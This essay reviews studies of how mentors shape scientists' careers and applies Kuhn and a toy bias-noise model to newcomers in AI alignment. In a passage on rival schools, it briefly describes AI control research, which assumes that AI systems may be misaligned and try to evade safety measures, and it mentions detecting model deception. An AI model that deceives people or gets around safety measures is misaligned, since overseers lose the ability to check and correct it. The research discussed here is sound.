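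Their own regression gives weak evidence that such help matters. Existing members of the National Academy of Sciences elect new ones. Students whose mentor belonged to the academy had about 2.1 times the odds of joining it, compared with 1.4 times for students whose mentor was a future prizewinner. For scientific prizes, the figures were about 1.5 times for a mentor in the academy and 2.1 times for a future prizewinner. So each honour seems to go most readily to students whose mentor received the same kind. These mentors may teach the kind of work that a particular set of judges likes, or they may know the judges. The estimates are imprecise, and the differences could be due to chance.

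### What selection could still explain

Mentors also choose their students, and a scientist who is good at spotting promising problems may also be good at spotting promising people. Ma and colleagues couldn't match mentors on this ability. Kirkus Reviews describes Brodie's judgement of talent as superb, and he hired Axelrod when Axelrod was only a technician. Part of Axelrod's later success may have come from qualities he already had, which Brodie noticed.

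Students also choose their supervisors. When Bernard Katz wanted to leave Germany in 1935, he had already won a prize for his own research, and he sought out the Nobel laureate A. V. Hill in London because he knew Hill's work. Katz won a Nobel Prize in 1970, so he appears in any count of laureates trained by laureates, but he evidently had some ability to recognise important work before Hill taught him.

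Top scientists may attract the best students, which Li and colleagues call an "ineradicable confounding factor", though they still think the collaboration itself is the more plausible explanation. Ma and colleagues tried to check for this. Students in the two groups got first jobs at similar universities and went on to supervise similar numbers of students, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores.

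These checks could easily miss a few more exceptional students. Suppose that mentors have no effect, that an exceptional student has a 20% chance of winning a prize, and that anyone else has a 0.5% chance. If two in every 100 students of ordinary mentors are exceptional, about 0.9% of their students will win prizes. If mentors who later win prizes attract seven in every 100, about 1.9% of their students will, which is 2.1 times the rate. These numbers are invented, but five more exceptional students in 100 would hardly change the average rank of first jobs or the average IQ. The other 93 could even have slightly weaker early records than their counterparts, which would fit the slow start.

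Selection of this kind is less likely to explain Waldinger's results, because the Nazi government dismissed professors without regard to which students they had attracted. The dismissals show that good teachers matter, but Waldinger measured jobs, publications and citations, not which problems students chose. Ma and colleagues come closer to isolating judgement, since the students they studied succeeded on topics of their own, but they had to assume that equally eminent mentors attract equally talented students. Nobody has yet studied which problems students choose when their mentors change for reasons unrelated to the students.

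## Does staying close to the mentor's topics help or hurt later work?

Ma and colleagues found that students did better the more their topics differed from their mentor's, which seems to be a reason to leave a mentor's agenda fairly early. Other researchers have found that new scientists do better when they stay close to their mentor's topics. The researchers defined success differently and studied different career stages, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

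### The first ten years

The best case for staying close is *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues. They studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained with 5,632 advisors at US research universities between 1985 and 2009 and later became faculty with their own labs. They measured how much each scientist's research agenda overlapped with the advisor's, then looked at the scientist's first ten years of independent work.

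Scientists with more overlap were more likely to win an R01, the standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health. They also won more of these grants and more money in total, published more papers, received more citations and had more papers among the most cited. Overlap had no relationship with how disruptive their early papers were. We'd expect less disruptive work if staying close had turned people into imitators, so this result doesn't support that concern, but it isn't much evidence that staying close helps either.

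Overlap with the advisor's topics could help because students pick up tacit knowledge that is most useful near those topics, or because they benefit from the advisor's reputation. It could hurt because reviewers doubt the student's independence, or because the student ends up competing with the advisor. Since overlap helped on balance, Ding and colleagues conclude that the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks, and they tried to work out which benefit was responsible.

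Overlap helped less as the advisor's status rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reputation were the main reason it helps. Ding and colleagues found this in two tests in an earlier version of the paper, which had a larger sample going back to 1972. One test compared academic siblings, meaning people trained by the same advisor. The other used the dates on which advisors won major scientific awards, because an award suddenly makes an advisor more prominent but can't change what former students already learned in the lab.

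For the published version, Ding and colleagues also compared fields of differing maturity. People in a young field have written down less of what they know, so newcomers presumably depend more on learning it in person. They report that the tests of status and maturity together support the tacit knowledge explanation.

The status tests are decent evidence against reputation as the explanation, but other explanations remain. Students who stay on a topic may be able to keep using the methods, materials and data they built up in the advisor's lab. And when the advisor is very famous, reviewers may give the advisor most of the credit for anything on the same topic, which would also shrink the benefit of overlap, whatever the students had learned.

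Even if tacit knowledge explains the benefit, it may not be the kind that helps someone choose problems. If the benefit depends on staying close to the advisor's topics, it probably comes from knowledge that is mainly useful on those topics, such as how to get an unreliable experiment to work or which published results to distrust. This is closer to tactical taste. The students could all have learned to choose problems too, but comparing those who stayed close with those who didn't wouldn't show it.

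We'd also expect grants to favor overlap, because panels want to know whether an applicant can do the proposed work, and someone who proposes more of what they did in training can easily show that they can. The citation results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the benefit of overlap. However, Ding and colleagues called the evidence on scientific impact weak in the earlier version, so I would put less weight on citations than on grants.

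### Thirty-year careers

The anatomist Giuseppe Levi trained three future Nobel laureates, Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini. All three moved into different fields from his and became better known than he was. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked whether this is typical of successful students. They analysed more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, using papers published between 1960 and 2021. Every scientist in the data had published at least 20 articles.

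To identify topics, they took all the papers by a mentor and a mentee and linked any two that some later paper had cited together. Papers on the same subject tend to form clusters in such a network, and each cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic. A topic counted as the mentor's if the mentor had published on it, and as new if only the mentee had. They then calculated

R = number of new topics ÷ number of all the mentee's topics.

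A mentee who worked on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones has an R of 1/2. R is 0 for someone who worked only on the mentor's topics and 1 for someone who worked on none of them.

Xing and colleagues also divided the mentor's topics into primary and secondary ones. A topic is primary if its share of the mentor's papers is above the median for the mentor's topics. Suppose five topics make up 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of a mentor's papers. The median is 15%, so the two largest topics are primary and the other three are secondary.

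The comparison of whole careers included only mentees who had published their first paper before 1990. The most cited fifth of these were more likely than mentees in general to combine the mentor's topics with new ones. They were less likely to work only on the mentor's topics and slightly less likely to avoid them completely. Values of R above about 0.7 to 0.8 were rarer among them than among everyone else.

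Xing and colleagues found the same preference for the middle when they measured distance in another way, by counting the average number of links between the mentor's papers and the mentee's. If d is this distance, they fitted a curve of the form

citation impact = a + bd + cd²,

where b is positive and c is negative. Impact rises with distance at first, peaks at d = −b/(2c), and then falls, which gives an upside-down U. The pattern appeared in all three sciences. It also held when they compared the wording of the papers instead of the citations, and when they adjusted for things like career length, the mentee's number of papers and the mentor's citations. But the full regression explained only about 16% to 20% of the variation in impact, including the part due to all those other factors. Choosing the ideal distance from a mentor clearly doesn't decide most of a career.

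Some mentees reached the top fifth and ended up with more impact than their mentor. These mentees built up impact quickly in the mentor's secondary topics. Early on, they gained about as much from new topics as from the mentor's primary ones, and later they gained more from the new ones. Mentees in general gained similar amounts from primary and secondary topics for about the first ten years, and gained more from new topics than from primary ones only after about twenty years.

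One of the mentor's secondary topics seems like a sensible place to start, because the mentor knows enough about it to give useful feedback but probably hasn't answered the best questions. But two features of the measure make the finding weaker than it looks.

Outdoing a mentor is much easier on a topic where the mentor has published little. In chemistry, about 37% of mentees had more impact than their mentor in secondary topics but not in primary ones, while only 1% did the reverse. Much of that difference probably follows from how primary and secondary topics are defined. This matters less for the overall comparison, because a mentee had to exceed the mentor's total impact to count as having surpassed them.

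The other problem is that advisors in these sciences often put their names on their students' papers. Suppose a student thinks of a project, does most of the work and publishes it with the advisor as a coauthor. Xing and colleagues would count this as one of the advisor's topics, and quite possibly a secondary one, since the advisor has few other papers on it. So some people who seem to have started on a mentor's secondary topics may have chosen their own problems from the beginning, and the data would wrongly count them as evidence for starting on the mentor's topics rather than for early independence.

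Coauthorship with the mentor was separately associated with lower impact. In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who wrote more papers with the mentor after the first five years had lower long-term impact. In physics, lower impact was associated with heavy coauthorship during the first five years. But in all three sciences, mentees who shared more collaborators with the mentor had higher impact, so people seem to benefit from meeting the mentor's colleagues.

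Mentees also had less impact when their mentor worked on many topics, perhaps because such mentors give less focused guidance, as Xing and colleagues suggest. Lin and colleagues had found that generalists did more original work and tended to train other generalists. Both findings could be true, because a paper can be original without collecting many citations. A newcomer choosing between a focused mentor and a wide-ranging one may be choosing between citations and originality.

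### Keeping old topics

Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) looked at short and long periods within one dataset of 239,931 mentor-mentee pairs in the biosciences (*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*). They measured "topic continuity", the share of a person's training topics that reappear in their later papers. A person who trained on four topics and later published on one of them scores 25%.

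This differs from overlap with the mentor, because a trainee can have topics the mentor never worked on. People in the sample for the five-year results had, on average, written only about a third of their training-period papers with their mentor. Still, the results are relevant, because someone who drops all their old topics has usually moved away from the mentor's work too.

Zeng and colleagues matched people with above-median continuity to similar people below the median. They measured success as the number of papers per year in highly cited journals, roughly the top 2.6% of all journals. In one comparison, they measured continuity in the first three years after training and counted papers published later. In the other, they measured both over the same years.

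| Years used to measure topic continuity | Years used to count papers | Difference in top-journal papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4–10 | +0.51 |
| 1–3 | 6–20 | +0.55 |
| 1–5 | 1–5 | +0.35 |
| 1–10 | 1–10 | −0.29 |
| 1–20 | 1–20 | −1.03 |

People who kept more of their old topics at the start published more later, but those who still had more of them over ten or twenty years published less. It may be best to stay with the old topics for a while and then leave them.

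But the last two rows can't show which came first. Someone may publish less because they stay with old topics, or may stay with old topics because they can't get the money and staff to start anything else. Zeng and colleagues suggest that successful people broaden their agendas, but note that these results don't demonstrate it. Adding new topics can't lower a person's continuity score. The person who returned to one topic out of four scores 25% whether they add no new topics or twenty. A low score means that someone dropped old topics, and they may not have added any new ones.

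The benefit of early continuity also becomes less certain with time. In a regression on all the pairs with complete data, people with ten percentage points more continuity published 3.7% more top-journal papers in years 4 to 10, and 2.5% more in years 6 to 20. Zeng and colleagues also estimated separately the chance of publishing any such papers and the number published by those who did. In years 6 to 20, neither was clearly related to early continuity.

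Their results for coauthorship agree fairly well with those of Xing and colleagues. Trainees who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor were more likely to publish in top journals during training, but the relationship reversed afterwards. People who published in top journals within five years of training had written 34% of their training-period papers with the mentor, compared with 46% for similar people who hadn't. The gap was larger over twenty years, at 30% and 46%. People who kept working with other coauthors from their papers with the mentor published more over every period.

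Zeng and colleagues warn against using this finding to recommend less collaboration with mentors. A trainee who writes several papers without the mentor may already have had unusual initiative, or may have happened to join a lab full of helpful colleagues. Stopping another trainee from writing with their mentor wouldn't give that trainee either advantage.

### Trainees with two mentors

A newcomer can also stay close to the topics of more than one mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who each had one mentor during their PhD and another as a postdoc. They compared the wording of abstracts by each trainee and the two mentors, leaving out papers any of them had written together. They counted a trainee as successful if the trainee later trained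 at least one student or postdoc, which 60% never did.

Trainees with two mentors were more likely to succeed if their work resembled each mentor's, but less likely if the mentors' work was similar. A trainee in the best position might, for example, learn to record from neurons in one lab and to build mathematical models in another, then use both to study a question neither mentor could have tackled alone.

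Liénard and colleagues interpret this as intellectual synthesis, though they point out that two dissimilar mentors also know more people between them who might offer a job. They checked whether trainees were simply moving to a more successful mentor or area for their postdoc, and found no sign that this explained the result. The number of people the mentors had trained predicted success better than any similarity between papers did. When they put everything into one model, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still helped predict success, but similarity to the PhD mentor did not. This could be because the later mentor teaches more, or because people apply for permanent jobs at the end of a postdoc and departments hire them for their current work.

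Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, used a different database, covering 95,502 people who earned PhDs in mathematics and related sciences after 1945 and before 2000. They measured success by the number of PhD students each person later supervised. Each additional supervisor a person had lowered the odds of never supervising anyone by about 28%, and raised the expected number of students by about 29% among those in a position to have any.

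For the 9,296 people with exactly two supervisors, Wuestman and colleagues also estimated how different the supervisors were. They counted the steps between the two supervisors in the academic family tree and defined diversity as 1 − 1/(number of steps). If one supervisor had taught the other, diversity is 0. If the same person had taught both, it is 1/2, and if they had no recorded ancestor in common, it is 1. Raising diversity from 0 to 1 increased the expected number of students by about 7%, but also increased the odds of having none by about 14%. They call diverse supervision a high-risk, high-gain strategy, because ideas from distant areas often don't fit together.

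That description seems to overstate such small effects. Academic family trees are also a crude guide to what people think. Liénard and colleagues found that the similarity of the mentors' papers helped predict who succeeded, while distance in the tree did not. I therefore trust their result more, at least for the life sciences. It gives some support for splitting training between two groups with different approaches, provided that newcomers learn enough from each to connect the two.

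### One career in two datasets

Three studies could describe the same career differently and all be right. Suppose a biologist trains on two of her advisor's topics and stays on them for the first ten years of her own lab, winning several grants. Over the next twenty years she opens up two new topics, which make her famous. Ding and colleagues would count her as a success with high overlap. Xing and colleagues would calculate an R of 1/2 and count her as a success with moderate independence. Ma and colleagues might well find that her topics ended up quite different from her advisor's.

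The findings conflict much less when we separate early grants and jobs from later recognition. People who stay close to their mentors' topics tend to win more grants in their first decade, and people who resemble their mentors are more likely to get an academic job. Committees make these decisions before a researcher has done much, so they must judge whom to trust with money or a position. Prizes and decades of citations come after other scientists have had time to use the work, and they go more often to people who have moved some distance from their mentors.

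The order of events matters too, and many of the apparent disagreements come from treating distance from the mentor as fixed over a whole career. Xing and colleagues tracked how people's impact shifted between topics over the years, and their most successful group moved outwards from the mentor's secondary topics. Zeng and colleagues' results fit this order, though the reservations about their later figures still apply.

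The people who do well early and the people who do well late may be mostly different people. Staying close to a mentor's topics might produce solid grant-winners who never do anything remarkable, while the eventual stars struggle for ten years on topics of their own. This isn't far-fetched, since the students of future prizewinners in Ma and colleagues' study started slowly. If so, staying close and then leaving would not combine the advantages of both. The oldest scientists in Ding and colleagues' sample finished training around 1985, so somebody could now check whether those whose early work overlapped most with their mentors' were still ahead after thirty years.

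### Missing people and unmeasured judgement

Most of this evidence leaves out people who failed early. Ding and colleagues included only people who became faculty members. Xing and colleagues included only people with at least 20 articles and, for their main results, careers of at least 30 years. They acknowledge that they can't count mentees who tried to become independent early and then left academia.

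Looking only at researchers who are still publishing could change the conclusion. Suppose 100 students stay close to their mentors' topics for five years, and 60 of them are still publishing thirty years later, with 1,000 citations each. Another 100 choose their own topics immediately, and only 30 of them are still publishing thirty years later, but with 1,500 citations each. Someone who looked only at those still publishing would conclude that early independence raises impact by 50%. But if everyone who stopped publishing is counted as having no citations, the students who stayed close average 600 citations and the others average 450. These numbers are invented, but people who choose their own topics early plausibly do drop out more often.

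Ding and colleagues study only people who were hired by universities, which could bias their results in either direction. If universities prefer candidates who have broken away from their advisors, those hired despite high overlap with their advisors' topics must have been impressive in other respects, and overlap will look better than it is. If universities see candidates with unusual topics as risky, those hired despite low overlap must have been impressive in other respects, and overlap will look worse than it is. Liénard and colleagues avoid some of this problem by including postdocs who never got an academic job, but they leave out anyone who quit before a postdoc and treat a good career in industry as a failure.

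The studies are also less independent than they appear, because Xing, Zeng, Liénard and their colleagues all relied on the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom. It covers the United States and neuroscience better than other places and fields, and recent researchers better than earlier ones. If it tends to omit students who left science quietly, all three research groups will have missed them.

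None of these researchers could assign topics at random, so ability may explain both why some people moved further from their mentor's topics and why they did well later. Someone with many good ideas has more reason to leave the mentor's topics and will find it easier to raise money for new ones. Adjusting for the number of papers someone published helps only a little, because prolific scientists aren't always good at choosing problems.

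Able students may also seek out particular advisors. Angrist and Diederichs (2024), in *Dissertation Paths*, studied economics PhDs from eight elite US universities. Students published more after graduating if their research was closer to their advisors' and if those advisors were prolific. Writing papers with an advisor made no difference. They then looked at whole universities to see whether advisors were causing the success. If strong students simply choose star advisors, hiring another star will change who works with whom, but the university's graduates won't publish more on average. The university-level evidence for causal effects was much weaker, and it was strongest for the advisors' own research output. If biomedicine follows a similar pattern, staying close to a mentor's topics could look more useful there than it is.

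Even a perfect experiment with these measures would not measure independent judgement. A scientist who changes topic because a new employer told them to has a high R, while one who spends a year seriously considering ten alternatives and decides the mentor was right has an R of 0. Xing and colleagues would record the first scientist as more independent, although the second exercised far more judgement.

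### How long to stay

Shah recommends deferring for about three years, but none of these studies tested that number. Xing and colleagues chose to divide coauthorship at five years, so their results can't show that five is a better stopping point than three or eight. In physics, heavy coauthorship already looked harmful before five years. Zeng and colleagues counted the first three years after graduation as part of training, because papers come out late. Their measure of early continuity therefore covers roughly the fourth to sixth years after graduation, and people who kept more of their old topics in those years went on to publish more. Ding and colleagues found benefits from overlap over a full decade of independent work.

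These periods are much longer than Shah's, but he was discussing whose judgement to follow, not which topics to work on. A researcher could stop deferring in year four and still work near the mentor's topics in year twelve, having found their own reasons to think the topics worthwhile. The career data are compatible with this. They support drifting away gradually more than leaving on any particular date, and they weigh against continuing to write most of one's papers with the mentor.

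These studies provide little evidence about very short apprenticeships. Everyone in the samples had years of training, so a twelve-week fellowship would barely show up in the data, and a fellow who leaves the mentor's topic afterwards isn't comparable to a chemist who leaves it after a PhD and a postdoc.

Starting on one of the mentor's secondary topics is probably the easiest idea to use. A mentor who works mainly on sparse autoencoders might also have written one paper on simple classifiers that detect harmful requests. A newcomer who took up the classifiers would have a mentor who understands the subject but is less committed to one view of it. The newcomer should first ask why the mentor wrote only one paper on it, since the mentor may have run out of time or found that the problem wasn't worth pursuing.

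## Can a senior researcher's judgement be trusted where nobody knows what works?

The career studies cover sciences whose experts broadly agree on what counts as a success. A good biologist's trainees learned from someone whose choices other biologists could check against decades of results. Alignment has no comparable record, so its apprentices might learn little more than their mentors' opinions, even if apprentices in those sciences learn to choose good problems.

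### Kuhn on training and tradition

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known argument that people learn to depart from a tradition by training within it. He presented it in a 1959 paper, *The Essential Tension*, at a conference on identifying scientific talent. Kuhn argued that normal research is a "highly convergent activity", in which scientists rely on a consensus they absorbed as students. He was responding to the usual view at the conference, that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and think divergently.

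According to Kuhn, students in a mature science learn from textbooks full of solved problems, which show them what matters and what a solution looks like. They then spend their careers on similar puzzles, and hardly any of them set out to start a revolution. But they sometimes get results the tradition can't explain, which he called anomalies. If enough anomalies build up, scientists may replace the tradition.

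Mercury's orbit illustrates why the training matters. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the orbit was rotating about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicted. They could detect and measure this discrepancy only because their training in Newton's theory let them calculate the pull of the other planets. Einstein's general relativity later explained it.

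If Kuhn is right, absorbing a mentor's framing can eventually help people discover what is wrong with it. However, the framing has to produce predictions precise enough to fail. Newton's theory did, but a student who believes that "interpretability will help us oversee advanced AI" can't yet say which result next month would count against that belief.

Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that scientists working within a paradigm are neither uncritical nor dogmatic, because their commitment to it is justified and they handle anomalies pragmatically. This reading answers early critics who thought Kuhn had made science sound irrational, but it also makes him less useful to alignment mentors. An astronomy student in 1850 had good reason to trust Newton's theory because it had been predicting the movements of planets for generations. An alignment apprentice has no such record to justify trusting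 an agenda just as firmly.

*Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) challenges Kuhn's argument on other grounds. Kuhn's assumptions held for individuals in isolated disciplines, but may not hold for the collaborative, interdisciplinary science that is now common. In a team, one person can know the tradition while another doubts it, so a newcomer who joins two sceptical teammates may not need years of immersion before the team can question the mentor's assumptions.

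### A field of rival schools

Kuhn thought that a paradigm helps scientists choose problems they can assume to have solutions. Without one, a problem could be like a jigsaw whose pieces come from two different boxes, and failing to solve it wouldn't be evidence of the solver's lack of skill. Alignment mentors can't assure newcomers that a problem has a solution. If a newcomer spends a year failing to detect deception from a model's internal numbers, they may have done the work badly, or the numbers may not contain what they were looking for.

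Mentors also start from conflicting assumptions. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent researchers work on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its outputs. This approach assumes, among other things, that models would find it hard to deceive people without practice. Researchers in AI control assume that early transformative AI systems are misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures, and ask how people could still get useful work out of them. Two mentors could easily give the same project an 8 and a 3 out of 10, each judging competently by their own assumptions.

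Researchers disagree about measurement too, even within a single area. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an interpretability survey, reports that different methods still use incompatible metrics, which makes progress hard to measure. Researchers often claim gains without adequately comparing their method with simple alternatives, such as testing the model's behaviour. The survey proposes testing methods together on whether their explanations are faithful to the model, complete, stable, causally valid and understandable to people. Until researchers adopt such tests, a student who learns to score well in one group may have learned a standard that the next group doesn't accept.

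Some parts of alignment have usable measures of success. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including compliance with their developers' specifications. The improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes. A mentor who works on compliance can see whether an approach improved it, so their judgement on that problem deserves some trust. But their students could still be wrong to assume that progress on compliance will help much with far more capable systems.

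Sparse autoencoders could count as a small tradition of this kind. As Kuhn would expect, people who knew the technique well designed the test that led them to move on from it. But students who had learned only to improve its reconstruction scores might not have thought of that test.

### Is anyone an expert?

In *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, Shevlane advised newcomers to "fit into an established paradigm". He had gradually absorbed senior colleagues' implicit worldviews and their sense of which problems mattered, and he thought most newcomers were too inexperienced to do paradigm-shifting work. Kulveit replied that this advice made sense for AI governance as Allan Dafoe, a senior researcher in that field, studied it. Dafoe broke the subject into a hierarchy of problems, so senior people could give newcomers the smaller ones. Kulveit thought this approach was more typical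 of fields with a paradigm than of fields that lack one or need a new one.

He also argued that a shared taste is part of what makes a field established, and that this taste more or less perpetuates itself, "sometimes beyond the point of usefulness". This could happen because senior people hire newcomers whose ideas they like, and ten years later those newcomers are hiring. Experts could then agree because they have all noticed the same truth, or just because they trained each other. Chemists can settle disagreements with experiments, but few experiments would settle a disagreement about how to align a much more capable AI system.

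Shah thought Shevlane's advice applied at least to technical AI safety. Some of Shah's reasons for distrusting newcomers' ideas apply to alignment better than others. Newcomers to alignment lack hands-on experience with models, and a mentor can supply plenty of it. They also don't know the existing work, though this matters less if much of that work was misdirected. Shah's point that newcomers misunderstand the field's goal is harder to apply, because senior alignment researchers disagree about what has to be solved.

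His evidence also came partly from an established field. Kulveit pointed out that AI PhD students at Berkeley have to succeed in machine learning, which has accepted standards, and Shah agreed that this made Shevlane's advice suit them particularly well. So his estimate that more than 95% of these students arrive with bad ideas can't show how often newcomers to alignment are wrong about alignment.

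Shah accepts that people shouldn't defer when there are no relevant experts, so he and Kulveit mostly disagree about whether alignment has any. It probably has experts in tactical taste but not in strategic taste. A senior researcher may have learned to predict which experiments on language models will fail by watching hundreds of them fail, but nobody has seen ten alignment agendas run to completion, so nobody has learned in the same way to predict which agendas will succeed.

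### General skills and specialised knowledge

Wentworth is sceptical of another thing mentors offer, their specialised knowledge. In *The Apprentice Experiment*, he claims that such knowledge is never what limits progress on a problem nobody understands. If it were, people who already had it could solve the problem.

*Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* contains his fuller argument. People can build a bridge or treat an infection with methods that usually work, so they benefit from practising those methods. Existing methods aren't enough for fusion power or understanding neural networks. Anyone hoping to outdo the specialists on such problems needs skills from elsewhere, such as building models, noticing bottlenecks and recognising when a tool from one subject applies to another.

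Wentworth's example is the card game Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player must find a set of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. To solve it efficiently, you can write the cards as a grid of ones and zeros, with a column for each card and a row for each colour, and apply a standard procedure that anyone who has taken a linear algebra course can carry out. The difficult step is noticing that the game is a linear algebra problem, and most courses give students little practice at that. Wentworth practised by keeping ten or twenty hard problems in mind, from ageing to beating the financial markets, and trying each new technique on them.

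If he is right, a newcomer who spends three years becoming an expert on one alignment agenda is mostly learning the wrong thing. But his argument shows only that the specialists' knowledge is not sufficient. It may still be necessary, and few people may have it. Two specialists who have never met might each know one of two facts that together solve a problem, or a crucial result might be only six months old. This seems especially likely in a small field that studies systems as new as language models. A newcomer with excellent general skills who had never trained a model would probably waste a lot of time.

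Wentworth still values mentors, since he thinks people learn many general skills best by working next to someone who has them. But his view gives newcomers a reason to choose a mentor for general ability rather than agenda, and perhaps to look outside alignment. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, he estimated that progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He had tried to train people to that level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, a few months on any mentor's project would do little.

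### A model of bias and noise

How long a newcomer should defer to a mentor depends on how wrong the mentor tends to be and on the kind of error. The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a newcomer wants to know how valuable a certain type of project is on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. A mentor rates k projects of that type. Each rating differs from the true value by a bias b, which comes from the mentor's framing and is the same every time, plus random noise with standard deviation s. When the newcomer averages the ratings, the noise partly cancels out but the bias doesn't:

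expected squared error from the mentor = b² + s²/k.

The newcomer could instead carry out m projects and average the results. These vary with luck and execution, so they have noise with standard deviation t, but assume for now that they have no bias:

expected squared error from one's own projects = t²/m.

Suppose s and t are both 2, the mentor gives 100 ratings, and the newcomer finishes three projects a year. If the mentor's bias is 1 point, the mentor's error is 1 + 4/100 = 1.04. The newcomer's own results have an error of 4/3 = 1.33 after one year and 4/6 = 0.67 after two, so they become more accurate than the mentor's ratings during the second year. If the bias is half a point, the mentor's error is 0.29, and the newcomer's results don't become more accurate until year five.

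| Mentor's bias | Mentor's error | Own projects needed to do better | Year this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 101 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 40 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, Shah's three years would be about right for a mentor with a bias of roughly 0.64. A newcomer with an almost unbiased mentor could sensibly defer for a whole career, but one with a badly biased mentor would learn more from a single project.

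Getting more advice from the same person hardly changes this. If the bias is 1, the mentor's error is 1.40 after ten ratings, 1.04 after a hundred and 1.004 after a thousand. Nanda argues that a mentor supplies many more labels than experience does. This argument is therefore strongest where noise is the main problem, as it often is when researchers choose experiments.

The newcomer can also combine the two sources. With a bias of 1, averaging the mentor's estimate with the newcomer's own after one year gives an error of (1.04 + 1.33)/4 = 0.59, much lower than that of either estimate alone. If the bias is half a point, the mentor's estimate should get more weight, but the newcomer's own results still add information. This favours doing some projects of one's own from the start over three years of complete deference followed by complete independence.

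The newcomer doesn't know how biased the mentor is and can't tell from the ratings alone, because a constant bias shifts them all by the same amount. The newcomer could compare the ratings with their own results, but those are noisy. A bias of 1 point would be twice the standard error of the difference only after 20 projects, which would take almost seven years. A newcomer who deferred until they had clear evidence of bias would defer for far too long.

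In a settled science, others have already done much of this comparison. Generations of chemists have seen which expert opinions held up, so a chemistry student has some reason to think a respected advisor's bias is small. Newcomers to alignment lack that reason. Their mentors may be nearly unbiased or badly biased, and the number of years for which it is useful to defer to them differs enormously between those cases.

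Beginners often carry out good ideas badly, which increases t, the noise in their own results. If t is 4 instead of 2, a newcomer needs 16 projects to do better than a mentor with a bias of 1, which takes until year six. Newcomers also get results from working on a mentor's problem. These can show whether the mentor's type of project is any good, but not whether the newcomer's own idea would have been better.

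### Asking a second mentor

Suppose the newcomer asks two mentors, each of whom gives 100 ratings. Their biases are independent, average zero across the field, and have an expected square of 1. Averaging their ratings reduces the expected bias term from 1 to 1/2, because one mentor's enthusiasm will sometimes offset the other's scepticism. Including noise, the error falls from 1.04 to 0.52. The newcomer's own results would not become more accurate than this until the third year, so it is reasonable to rely on advice for longer with a second mentor.

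If the two mentors share a framing and therefore have the same bias, the second barely helps. The error falls only to 1.02, because extra ratings reduce the noise and nothing else. Most mentors will be somewhere in between. For n mentors whose biases have a correlation of r, the expected bias term is

r + (1 − r)/n.

If the correlation r between mentors' errors is 0.5, averaging the judgements of ten mentors reduces the error variance to 0.55 of a single mentor's, and no number of mentors can reduce it below 0.5. Two mentors with unrelated biases do slightly better than ten who share that much of their framing.

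The lack of a paradigm may be an advantage here, because a newcomer to alignment can ask both someone in iterative alignment and someone in control, whereas physicists who learned from the same textbooks probably share most of their blind spots. Liénard and colleagues found that life scientists did better with dissimilar mentors, which also suggests that varied advice helps, although they measured careers rather than judgement.

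But alignment researchers may share more biases than their disagreements suggest. TsviBT says many of them once deferred to Yudkowsky. People with rival agendas can also have the same funders. Wentworth thinks most of the field favours problems that are easy to make progress on. If he is right, consulting more alignment researchers won't average out that bias. The newcomer would need to ask someone outside the field, who may know too little about it to give useful ratings.

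### Who judges the results?

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the results of a newcomer's own projects are unbiased. An experiment can show whether a classifier detects deception in a particular test, but to learn whether the project was worth doing, the newcomer usually has to ask reviewers, funders and senior colleagues. These often include the mentor whose judgement the newcomer was trying to check.

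In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth gives a hypothetical example of how this could mislead people. One newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Another works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks the second newcomer has made no progress on any problem that is likely to matter, but says that such progress is much harder to measure than output.

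Wentworth now calls his hope that alignment would acquire a paradigm "basically dead", because the consensus that has formed is mostly around easy problems. One reviewer of his post replied that much of this was sensible prioritisation of problems people can solve, and thought most of the post reflected a difference in taste between Wentworth and the average alignment researcher. Wentworth notes that the selection he describes would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. So whether Wentworth or the reviewer is right, a newcomer in the debate researcher's position can't learn much about their own taste from continued funding.

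To include this in the model, let c be the bias in how people judge the newcomer's results. The error from the newcomer's own projects becomes c² + t²/m. If the mentor's bias is 1 and the judges share half of it, c is 0.5. The newcomer then needs six projects rather than four to do better than the mentor, and the error stays above 0.25 however many projects they do. If the judges share all of the mentor's bias, the newcomer needs more than 100 projects, because experience and the mentor's advice are then equally biased and differ only in noise.

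Working independently doesn't guarantee independent feedback. Someone could turn down every problem on a mentor's list, spend five years on their own ideas, and still end up with the mentor's taste because they kept the ideas that the mentor's friends praised.

Newcomers can reduce this bias by deciding in advance what would count as failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before seeing results, as one of several enforceable norms for the field. It builds on Nora Ammann's work on what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress.

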